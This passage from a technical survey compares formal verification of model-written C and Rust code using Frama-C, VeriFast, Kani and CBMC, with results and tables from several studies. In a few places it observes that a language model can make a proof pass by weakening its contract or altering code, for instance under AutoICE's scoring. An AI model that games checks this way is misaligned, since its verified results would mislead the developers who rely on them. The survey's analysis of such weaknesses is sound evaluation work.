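WP cannot work backwards through an unknown number of iterations, so the developer has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every iteration. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoICE*, give a function for finding the largest element of an array, shown here with different variable names:

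```c
/*@ requires n > 0;
    requires \valid_read(v + (0..n-1));
    assigns \nothing;
    ensures \forall integer j; 0 <= j < n ==> v[j] <= \result;
    ensures \exists integer j; 0 <= j < n && v[j] == \result; */
int arraymax(int *v, int n) {
    int best = v[0];
    /*@ loop invariant 0 <= i <= n;
        loop invariant \forall integer j; 0 <= j < i ==> v[j] <= best;
        loop invariant \exists integer j; 0 <= j < i && v[j] == best;
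        loop assigns i, best;
        loop variant n - i; */
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        if (best < v[i]) best = v[i];
    return best;
}
```

As Kani does with loop contracts, WP has to prove that each invariant holds when the loop starts and that every iteration preserves it.

The second invariant is that `best` is at least as large as every element checked so far. This is true at the start, when `i` is 1 and `best` is `v[0]`. Each iteration preserves it by comparing `best` with the next element. When the loop ends, the first invariant gives i ≤ n and the failed loop test gives i ≥ n, so `i` equals `n`. The second invariant then covers the whole array, as the first postcondition requires. The loop variant, `n - i`, lets WP prove that the loop ends.

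These annotations are easy to get slightly wrong. In one of Luo and colleagues' runs, the model wrote `i < n` instead of `i <= n` in the first invariant. The program was correct, but the proof failed because the invariant was false after the last iteration. An unproved goal can come from a bug in the code, a mistake in the contract, a bad invariant or a prover timeout.

The function has ten annotation clauses for six lines of C, but the proof covers arrays of any permitted length. A similar invariant would cover the corrected loop in `make_ramp` for every valid `n` without unrolling.

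### VeCoGen and contracts written by experts

VeCoGen, which Sevenhuijsen and colleagues built in 2024, has a model write the code and a person write the contract. Its inputs are an ACSL contract, an English description, a function signature and a set of unit tests. It works in rounds:

1. The model writes ten candidate functions.
2. The GCC compiler checks that each candidate compiles, and Frama-C tries to prove it using WP and RTE. VeCoGen stops as soon as one candidate passes.
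3. If none passes, VeCoGen picks the candidate that passes the most unit tests, breaking ties at random.
4. The model receives that candidate with the compiler's or verifier's messages and writes ten more. This can happen up to ten times.

The tests only help to choose which candidate to improve. A candidate that passes them all still needs a proof.

Sevenhuijsen and colleagues tried VeCoGen on 15 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. They chose only problems that could be solved without a loop and whose contract an expert could write within three hours. The reference solutions had 1 to 20 lines, with a median of 9, and the contracts had 11 to 50 lines, with a median of 25.

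With GPT-3.5 Turbo, VeCoGen solved nine problems in the first round and 13 after feedback. Frama-C took between 0.8 and 15.1 seconds to verify each solution. The whole process took between 5 seconds and about six and a half minutes for solved problems, and around 20 minutes for each of the two failures.

One problem the model failed to solve was about minimising failed exams. The correct answer is 3n − k, or 0 if that is negative, where `n` is the number of exams and `k` a budget. The model kept writing loops, although the prompt forbade them, and its last attempt returned `(k + 1) / 2`. With four exams and a budget of 10, this gives 5 instead of 2. GPT-4o solved 14 of the 15 problems, including the other one this model failed, and Llama 3.1 70B solved all 15.

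The feedback may have helped less than these results suggest. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 12 problems when it wrote 100 candidates at once without feedback, only one fewer than with the full procedure, which allowed a similar number of candidates.

The formal contract was also more useful for checking code than for writing it. The model solved 13 problems when the prompt contained only the English description, 13 when it contained both the description and the contract, and 8 when it contained only the contract. In all three versions, Frama-C checked the code against the contract.

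### Three modules from Scania trucks

In *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software*, Patil, Ung and Nyberg (2024) tried a simpler version of this approach on production code from the truck manufacturer Scania. The code had never been public, so the models can't have seen it in training. The three modules contain no loops or recursion, and a scheduler calls each of them every 10 milliseconds.

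GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 each made one attempt per module with each of seven combinations of ACSL contracts, detailed English requirements and high-level English requirements, and received no feedback. The counts below include only attempts for which Frama-C proved every goal.

| Module | Size of original | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil level warning | 200 lines | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
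| Brake light activation | 400 lines | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Power steering backup | 150 lines | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

According to the paper's conclusion, verification succeeded for two of the three modules, but its tables show at least one full proof for each of the three. The verified functions were 16 to 38 lines long. No attempt succeeded with only high-level requirements, such as "if there is a brake light request, then the truck lights shall be activated". Each combination was tried only once, so the other differences between prompts may be due to chance.

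Patil and colleagues then used DiffKemp, an equivalence checker, to compare the generated code with Scania's original. DiffKemp could not show that any generated program was equivalent to the original. One reason was that they had converted variables that existed only in the contract into real program variables, so the generated code changed more global variables than the original. Another was that the contracts did not describe everything the original did.

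A contract can leave some behaviour unspecified. For example, one rule requires the brake lights to be enabled if the truck is in a suitable operating state and the supply voltage is not low. Taken alone, this rule also permits code that enables the brake lights all the time. Other rules may forbid that, but wherever the contract leaves behaviour unspecified, the model chooses what the code does and the proof doesn't check that choice.

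The power steering results suggest that such gaps existed. DiffKemp sorted five verified GPT-4 Turbo programs into three groups and could show equivalence only within each group. The tool sometimes fails to match equivalent programs whose structures differ, so there may be fewer than three distinct behaviours, but Patil and colleagues conclude that the contract allowed several interpretations. They also ask whether writing a complete contract takes more effort than the model saves by writing the code. It probably does for short, loop-free functions like VeCoGen's, unless the contract is needed anyway for certification or for verifying code that calls the function.

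### AutoICE writes both sides

AutoICE has the model write the contract too, so the user doesn't have to write it by hand. Given an English description, the model writes the C code, then uses both the description and the code to write the ACSL annotations. AutoICE produces five such programs and improves them with an evolutionary search that combines pairs of good candidates and sometimes revises the result further.

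Each candidate scores one point if Frama-C accepts its syntax and another if WP proves all its goals. The search stops at the first candidate with two points, or after five generations.

The table shows the share of tasks on which WP proved everything, averaged over five runs. The repair loop is a simpler method that returns Frama-C's errors to the model and has about the same limit on model calls as AutoICE.

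| Tasks | Model | One attempt | Repair loop | AutoICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 with detailed descriptions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.9% | 85.4% | 90.4% |
| 12 with short descriptions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| 12 with short descriptions | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 65.0% | 88.3% |

The detailed descriptions give preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants in English. The short ones describe only what the function should do, which is closer to how most developers would ask for code. The 23-point gain over the repair loop on the short descriptions, which the paper's abstract emphasises, comes from one model on 12 tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gain on the same tasks was less than two points. Verifier feedback clearly helps, but the evolutionary search seems to add much less for the stronger model.

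A proof from AutoICE also shows less than one from VeCoGen. VeCoGen starts from an expert's contract, so a proof shows that the code meets a specification the model did not write. In AutoICE, the model writes both the code and the contract, so a proof shows only that the two agree. If a user asked for the position of the largest element and the model misread this as the largest element itself, it could write `arraymax` with the contract above, and WP would prove every goal.

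The scoring makes weak contracts more likely. A function that always returns 0, with the postcondition `\result >= 0`, would score two points for any request. The prompts ask the model to keep the program consistent with the description, but no separate check enforces this. The search keeps the first contract it can prove, much like the loops that revise code until an analyzer reports no more problems.

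Luo and colleagues report how many programs verified, but not how many contracts matched the descriptions. Researchers who graded KaPilot's Rust contracts found about a third of those that passed Kani inadequate, and a similar problem here would not be surprising. The reported success criterion also requires only that WP's goals be proved and does not mention RTE. Without RTE, the first version of `absolute` would count as verified despite its overflow.

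A person can restore some of the lost assurance by reading the contract. For `arraymax`, this means reading two `ensures` clauses and two `requires` clauses. The reader can skip the loop annotations because WP checks them. Reading the contract might take as long as reading the six lines of code, but it saves more effort when a short contract describes a complicated algorithm, as it does for sorting.

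### The supply of verified C

Models have had few examples of ACSL to learn from. For *CASP*, Hertzberg, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2025) searched about 25.7 million C files from public repositories and found ACSL in 2,958 of them. Of those, 1,180 depended only on the standard C library, and Frama-C could verify 292 of the 1,180 without changes.

They gave the other 888 files to Gemini 2.0 Flash, along with Frama-C's error messages, for up to seven rounds of repair. This produced 177 more verified files, a success rate of 20%. The prompt told the model to leave the C code alone unless a change was absolutely necessary, so most repairs presumably changed the annotations. Such a repair can succeed by weakening a contract, which is one reason the researchers also inspected the final examples by hand.

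The resulting dataset, CASP, contains 506 functions, each with a contract that Frama-C has proved it satisfies. Researchers can use it to test whether a model can write the code from the contract or the contract from the code. CASP is much larger than VeCoGen's set of 15 problems, but its functions are still mostly short, and none depends on another function in its file.

### Contracts for code that already exists

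*AutoACSL* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) tested how well newer models write contracts for existing C code, using 604 programs from CASP and three other collections. The same method could annotate model-written code, although the programs in this study were not written by models for it.

AutoACSL analyses the program's structure to find its arithmetic, loops and return values, then puts this information in the prompt. In one example, a function sums an array and divides by its size. Given only the code, the model required the size to be positive, which prevents division by zero, but did not guard against overflow in the sum. When the prompt listed the arithmetic operations, the model also added a limit on the sum.

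| Model | Contracts without syntax errors | Fully proved, of those | Fully proved, of all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| Grok 4.1 | 74% | 91% | 67% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The calculation takes the paper's 96% as a share of the contracts without syntax errors, as the paper's introduction does. Grok's 91% could not be a share of all programs, because only 74% of its contracts had valid syntax.

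These rates are for a different task from VeCoGen's. AutoACSL derives the contract from the code, so a proof can show that the code avoids run-time errors under the stated preconditions, but not that it does what its author wanted.

A fully proved contract can also mislead callers. In *AutoFraming*, also from 2026, Zhou, Luo and Xu give this example, slightly rewritten here:

```c
int parse_value(const uint16_t *buf, uint16_t len, uint16_t *eaten) {
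    if (buf == NULL || eaten == NULL || len < 2) return -1;
    *eaten = buf[0];
    *eaten += buf[1];
    return 0;
}
```

An earlier tool, Preguss, produced a contract that requires `buf` to be readable and `eaten` to be a valid pointer, and allows the function to change only `*eaten`. Frama-C proved it in full. But a caller can satisfy this contract and still get a wrong result by passing the address of `buf[1]` as `eaten`. If `buf` holds 3 and 5, the first assignment overwrites the 5 with a 3, so the function stores 6 instead of 8.

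The missing condition is `\separated`, which requires that two regions of memory don't overlap. A postcondition that the final value of `*eaten` equals the sum of the two original values should have revealed the omission, because WP could not have proved that postcondition without `\separated`.

AutoFraming works out such conditions by program analysis and doesn't let the model delete them. On 84 functions from real C projects, it produced contracts with no detected errors in their memory clauses for 78, compared with 28 for Preguss. Yet the provers had proved 94% of the goals from Preguss's contracts, so the proof rate is a poor measure of how complete a contract is.

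Weak contracts also cause proofs of other functions to fail. If the contract for `absolute` guarantees only a non-negative result, WP can't verify a caller that needs the result to equal `x` or `-x`. *SpecAgent* (2026) addresses these dependencies with an agent that can revise earlier specifications.

### VeriFast and separation logic

In ACSL, someone has to remember to state that two pointers don't overlap, whereas separation logic builds this into its notation. *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis* (Suresh, Korczynski and Vanegue, 2026) introduces the two main symbols. The formula p ↦ 3 means that the memory cell at address `p` contains 3. The formula p ↦ 3 ⋆ q ↦ 5 means that the cells at `p` and `q` are different and contain 3 and 5 respectively. If the program then writes 7 to the cell at `p`, the result is p ↦ 7 ⋆ q ↦ 5, and nobody has to add that the cell at `q` is unchanged.

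These formulas also act as permissions. A function may use only the cells in its precondition, and when it returns, it gives back the cells in its postcondition. A caller of `parse_value` would have to supply the cells of `buf` and a separate cell for `eaten`. It could not supply `buf[1]` for both, so the faulty call would fail verification. Freeing a block of memory gives up permission to use it, so verified code cannot use or free it again.

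VeriFast is a verifier for C, Java and Rust that uses this logic. It follows each path through a function symbolically and tracks the cells the function holds. If verification succeeds, the function meets its contract and makes no invalid memory accesses, as long as its callers meet the precondition. VeriFast can also detect memory leaks, which are cells that the function holds but never frees or hands back.

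The same permissions can prevent data races, which Kani can't detect. A lock can hold the permission for the memory it protects, so a thread receives the permission when it takes the lock and returns it on release. Two threads can't both have permission to write to the same cell, but threads that only read can each hold a fraction of the permission.

For Rust, VeriFast is most useful for `unsafe` code, which the compiler can't fully check.

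VeriFast requires more annotation than ACSL. A linked list, for example, can have any number of nodes, so the developer defines a predicate such as "`p` is null, or `p` points to a node whose `next` field points to another list". The developer then adds commands that unfold this definition before the code accesses a node and fold it again afterwards. Some proofs also need lemmas, such as one showing that joining two lists produces a list. A model has to get all of this right in addition to the preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants that ACSL also needs, so AutoACSL's success rates are a poor guide to how well models would do with VeriFast.

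Researchers have tested models more on writing these annotations than on writing new programs for VeriFast. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Generate Verifiable Specifications* (2024) checked whether GPT-4o's annotated C files preserved the intended behaviour, whether VeriFast verified them, and whether the verified specifications contained redundant or ambiguous parts. Checking behaviour separately matters because a model can make a file verify by changing the code or weakening its contract.

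*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) extends the comparison to more models and prompts, starting with ten models and keeping the best three. It also examines the errors in files that fail to verify and how to fix them. In both studies, the model starts from a program and a description of its intended behaviour. Success therefore shows that the model can help verify existing code, but is only indirect evidence about the safety of C or Rust that the model writes from scratch.

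## What a passing verdict guarantees, compared across the cases

A checker usually reports success in a word or two, such as "verified". Written out in full, the verdict is a conditional sentence:

> For this entry point, none of these properties fails if the inputs meet these assumptions, the functions outside the check behave as modelled, no loop runs past this bound, and the tool itself is correct.

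Amusuo and colleagues describe AutoSOUP's guarantee in much the same way. It covers executions that stay within the scope, loop bounds and assumptions written into the harness.

### Two verdicts written out

Suppose someone corrects the loop in `make_ramp`, adds a null test after `malloc`, and runs a bounded model checker on the C harness that limits `n` to 1000. The bound allows 1000 iterations and unwinding assertions are on. If the check passes, the full verdict is:

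- Entry point: the harness, which calls `make_ramp` once.
- Inputs: `n` is between 1 and 1000, and `k` is between 0 and `n` − 1.
- Outside functions: `malloc` returns either null or a new block of the requested size.
- Loops: at most 1000 iterations, and the unwinding assertion shows that no permitted `n` needs more.
- Properties: no signed overflow, no access through a null pointer or outside a block, and `a[k] == k` whenever the allocation succeeds.
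- Tool: the checker and its solver are correct, and the real compiler and machine match the checker's model, for example in using a 32-bit `int`.

With a bound of 10 and unwinding assertions off, the same successful result would cover only values of `n` up to 10. This is how ESBMC could report success on a contest program whose counter overflows after two billion steps.

The deductive proof of `arraymax`, the function that finds the largest element of an array, has a different full form:

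- Entry point: `arraymax`, called from anywhere.
- Inputs: `n` is positive and `v` points to `n` readable integers.
- Outside functions: none, because `arraymax` calls no others.
- Loops: any number of iterations.
- Properties: the result is an element of the array and no element is larger, the function changes none of its caller's memory, and the loop ends. If the RTE plugin also ran, there is no overflow or invalid read.
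- Tool: WP derived the right goals, the provers are correct, and the compiler agrees with Frama-C about what the C code means.

The proof removes the bound but keeps a condition on the inputs, which every caller still has to meet.

A passing verdict doesn't always guarantee that a loop ends. Delmas and colleagues explain that Kani's postconditions apply only to calls that return normally. A function that loops forever could therefore satisfy any postcondition, so Kani prints a warning when a loop contract doesn't name a quantity that shrinks.

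### The ten cases side by side

The first table shows what a pass covers in each case.

| Case | Property | Source of the specification | Main assumptions | Loop bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-constrained TypeScript | Values fit their types | Language rules and declared types | Casts such as `as any` are truthful | None |
| Semgrep and CodeQL | No rule matches | Rule authors | The rules cover the weakness | Does not apply |
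| Analyzer repair loop | No rule matches the final version | Rule authors | The rules cover the weakness | Does not apply |
| ESBMC on FormAI | Default safety properties | Tool defaults | Library models are accurate | One iteration in 2023, k-induction in 2024 |
| ESBMC on contest C++ | Default safety properties | Tool defaults | Library models are accurate | Ten iterations, unwinding assertions off |
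| BMC-Agent on VibeOS | Selected safety properties and contracts | Tool defaults and a language model | Callers meet the contracts, and stubs are accurate | Set for each function |
| Kani on Rust's standard library | No panic or checked undefined behaviour, plus some contracts | Tool defaults and people | One thread, no aliasing errors | Varies, none with loop contracts |
| VERT, from C to Rust | Same output as the original | The original program | The WebAssembly version behaves as intended | Raised until complete or out of time |
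| LLM-Vectorizer with Alive2 | Refines the original loop | The original loop | Arrays don't overlap, and iterations are a multiple of eight | One vector iteration |
| VeCoGen with Frama-C | Meets its contract, no run-time errors | An expert | Callers meet the precondition | None |

The second table shows how much code received a verdict and what resources the check used. The figures come from the main experiment in each case.

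| Case | Share of code with a verdict | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Type-constrained TypeScript | All finished programs, with the official compiler | 39–52% more generation time |
| Semgrep and CodeQL | All programs | Little computing, but almost half of Semgrep's flags were wrong |
| Analyzer repair loop | All programs | 1.7 times the output tokens with DeepSeek |
| ESBMC on FormAI | 70% in 2024 | Up to 500 seconds per program |
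| ESBMC on contest C++ | 40% | Up to 60 seconds per program, after source edits |
| BMC-Agent on VibeOS | At most 599 of 600 functions | About $0.15 per function |
| Kani on Rust's standard library | 35% of functions verified | 69 minutes for each code change |
| VERT, from C to Rust | 41% passed the bounded check, 3% the full one | Up to 120 seconds per check and 20 attempts |
| LLM-Vectorizer with Alive2 | 75% of the loops that had passed tests | Up to 100 attempts per loop |
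| VeCoGen with Frama-C | 13 of 15 functions proved | 11 to 50 lines of expert contract per function |

The shares can't rank the tools, because the samples are too different. VeCoGen's tasks, for example, had no loops.

The cases differ most in where the specification comes from. Nobody has to write the default properties, but they cover only safety. An original program specifies the whole behaviour without extra work, including its bugs. An expert's contract can describe what the code should do, but takes hours to write. A model can write a contract in minutes, but if the same model also wrote the code, a proof may show only that the code and the contract agree.

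### Bounded proofs in open-source projects

Most of these results come from experiments, but Kolyakov and colleagues studied the checks that developers keep in their repositories. They chose 24 projects from 457 candidates, favouring popular and mature ones. Half of the projects used CBMC and half used Kani. People probably wrote most of the 2,005 checks, since only 5.2% showed signs of AI assistance.

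The median harness has seven lines and one assumption about the inputs. The largest loop bound in a check is typically two, although one check used 1,515. Only three projects used loop invariants.

Developers mostly keep the tools' default settings. The CBMC projects had 96.9% of the default properties switched on but only 52.8% of the optional ones. The Kani projects used all the default properties and none of the optional ones. Only two projects checked for memory leaks.

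When Kolyakov and colleagues reran the checks, 1,896 finished within 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory, and another 52 finished with larger limits. The median check took 0.62 seconds. None found a property violation, as expected of checks that projects already maintain.

The checks cover a median of 98% of the reachable lines in their targets. But the projects have between 35 and 12,570 functions each, and no project's checks reach more than 264 of them, so most functions in the largest projects have no verdict.

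Some of the passing checks were also wrong. Kolyakov and colleagues found specification errors in 35 harnesses from ten projects, and 34 of these still verified successfully. One, from Amazon's s2n-tls library, looks like this with shortened names:

```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

The developer wanted to combine two bytes into one number and compare it with `*dest`. But C evaluates `==` before `|`, so the assertion holds whenever `hi` is not zero, whatever `*dest` contains. In the Rust library x86_64, a condition meant to identify the inputs that cause a panic was true for every input, so the proof that all other inputs are safe covered no inputs.

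The 35 errors are under 2% of the checks, but the true number is probably higher because a researcher reviewed only the specifications that a language model had flagged as suspicious.

### How many known bugs the proofs find

Passing checks don't show how many bugs they would catch. To measure this in *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) put 89 known memory-safety defects back into the four embedded operating systems on which AutoSOUP later ran. A unit proof is a harness with its stubs and loop bounds.

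The people who wrote the 73 unit proofs knew that each function had once contained a defect, but not what the defect was. They set every loop bound to one and raised it only when CBMC could not reach some of the code. They added assumptions only to remove errors they judged to be false.

| Outcome | Defects |
|---|---|
| Found by the original proof | 66 |
| Found after raising a loop bound | 4 |
| Found after allowing longer strings | 1 |
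| Found after including more files | 3 |
| Missed because CBMC ran out of memory | 10 |
| Missed for other reasons | 5 |

The fairest estimate of the detection rate is the 74% in the first row, because the researchers made the changes behind the next three rows after learning what each proof had missed. Two of the five other misses involved `sprintf`, a C function that CBMC doesn't support.

The proofs also exposed 19 new defects. By the time of the paper, maintainers had fixed five and assigned them public vulnerability numbers.

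Writing a proof took a median of 72 minutes, and the median proof covered 185 lines. Amusuo and colleagues calculate that an engineer could verify about 1,200 lines a day at this rate, compared with 75 at Amazon Web Services. The comparison overstates the difference because they timed only the last 21 proofs, after practising on the first 52, and left out the work of setting up each operating system's build, while the Amazon figure is for an engineer who was new to the method.

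They also examined eight proofs that FreeRTOS's own engineers had written. One assumed an invalid packet length, so it covered only 11% of the code it was supposed to check. A coverage report would have revealed this mistake but not the misplaced `==` in s2n-tls, because CBMC does reach that assertion.

### Small inputs and short executions

Bounded checking relies on the small-scope hypothesis, the idea that most bugs appear on small inputs. For memory errors, the evidence mostly supports it. The original proofs found 66 of the 89 defects, and larger loop bounds or longer strings exposed only five more. Of the 92 loops that needed a bound above one, 58 needed only two or three. In the FormAI-v2 sample, a single iteration was enough to expose most of the faulty programs.

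"Small" here means a short execution, not a small number. Even with a single iteration, the checker considers every 32-bit value of `n`.

This evidence is limited to 89 defects that were already public, and undiscovered bugs may need longer executions. The bounds of two and three were also enough to reach all the code, but reaching a line does not always expose its defects. Four of the five defects that the original bounds missed involved copying a string into a fixed-size buffer. One iteration of the copying loop reaches every line in it, but the overflow happens only when the string is longer than the buffer.

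Raising every loop bound works poorly. In AutoSOUP's evaluation, an existing verifier, Seeker, used a bound of 20 for every loop. It timed out on 23 of 57 functions, returned errors on 12, and exposed 25 of 60 known vulnerabilities. AutoSOUP exposed 40, partly because it raised only the bounds that affected a nearby memory access. For a string copy, the obvious bound is just above the buffer size.

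### Light checks or full proofs

The case for light checks is that they need no specification, take little effort and find real defects. The Rust time library Hifitime is evidence for all three. Its author had no substantial experience of formal verification, yet the first 11 harnesses, which checked only for panics, exposed eight categories of bug that 78 existing tests had missed.

Proving more about a program usually means writing more proof text. Delmas and colleagues cite case studies in which Verus, a deductive verifier for Rust, needed about five lines of proof per line of code. Hifitime's later contracts took only 125 annotations for a library of 9,500 lines, but the properties they prove are simpler.

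When the unwinding assertions pass, no permitted input exceeds the bound, so a parser that rejects packets above a small fixed size may need nothing more than a bounded check. Without that result, an attacker can look for inputs beyond the bound, which is one argument for full proofs. The string-copying defects show that this is a real concern, since an overlong string is one of the first things an attacker would try. An attacker can also break an assumption about the inputs, and a deductive proof has the same weakness if nobody has checked the callers.

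The other argument, which has stronger evidence, is that a program can satisfy every safety property and still fail to do its job. In Mahmud and colleagues' experiment, about four-fifths of the model-written programs that failed a test triggered no sanitizer report. In Hifitime, two durations could compare as equal while one also compared as less than the other. This doesn't cause a crash, but code that sorts or searches durations may go wrong.

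Kani checks for panics and overflows by default, so a suitable harness without contracts could have found two of the six bugs that Delmas and colleagues found with contracts. One is a panic on taking the absolute value of the smallest 64-bit integer, and the other is an overflow in a calendar check. Delmas and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they say that panic checks could not have expressed any of the six.

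Removing a bound addresses the argument about the attacker, but checking whether the program does its job requires a better property. Checks of that property can also be bounded. All 12 Kani projects and half of the CBMC projects that Kolyakov and colleagues studied check whether some function returns the right result, mostly without loop invariants.

The unbounded proof of Firecracker's greatest-common-divisor function shows only that the result is positive. The bounded harness also asserts that the result divides both inputs, but it was too slow to finish for 64-bit inputs. If both inputs were below 256, the loop would run at most 12 times and the check would probably finish. The two checks together would establish more than either alone.

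For code that reads untrusted data, removing the bound or showing that it is large enough is probably worth the work. For most other code, a functional check on small inputs seems a better use of that time.

### Combining checks

Combining two checks helps most when they miss different things, but Semgrep and CodeQL largely miss the same vulnerable programs. Together they caught 58% of the vulnerable programs in Firouzi and Ghafari's sample. They would have caught about 70% if their misses had been independent.

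One check can also establish what another assumes. The harness for `make_ramp` covers `n` only up to 1000. If an interval analysis shows that every call in the program passes a value between 1 and 1000, the two results together cover every call. But if the analysis also takes the limit of 1000 from a comment in the code, both results depend on the same unchecked claim.

Checking functions separately can miss errors in how they interact. For example, one function may free memory that another later uses. If each harness gives its function a valid pointer, both checks can pass. Finding the error requires a harness that includes both functions, or contracts that track which functions may use the memory, as in separation logic.

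Amazon's s2n-quic project runs the same harness as a fuzz test and as a Kani proof. Fuzzing runs the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on Kani's model of Rust, while Kani can reach rare inputs that fuzzing misses. But a mistake in the harness's assertions affects both.

Different tools can also miss the same errors because they define an error in the same narrow way. AutoSOUP missed two known vulnerabilities in which a write ran past the end of one field in a structure but stayed inside the structure, because CBMC reports a write only if it leaves the whole object. Running AddressSanitizer as well would normally not catch these errors, because it guards the space around an object, not the fields inside it.

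Developers can look for shared gaps by introducing bugs on purpose and seeing whether any check reports them. In `make_ramp`, changing `i < n` back to `i <= n` should trigger the bounds check. Filling the array with zeros should trigger only the assertion that `a[k] == k`. In s2n-tls, no check would fail if `*dest` were corrupted while `hi` is not zero, which would lead the developer to the misplaced `==`.
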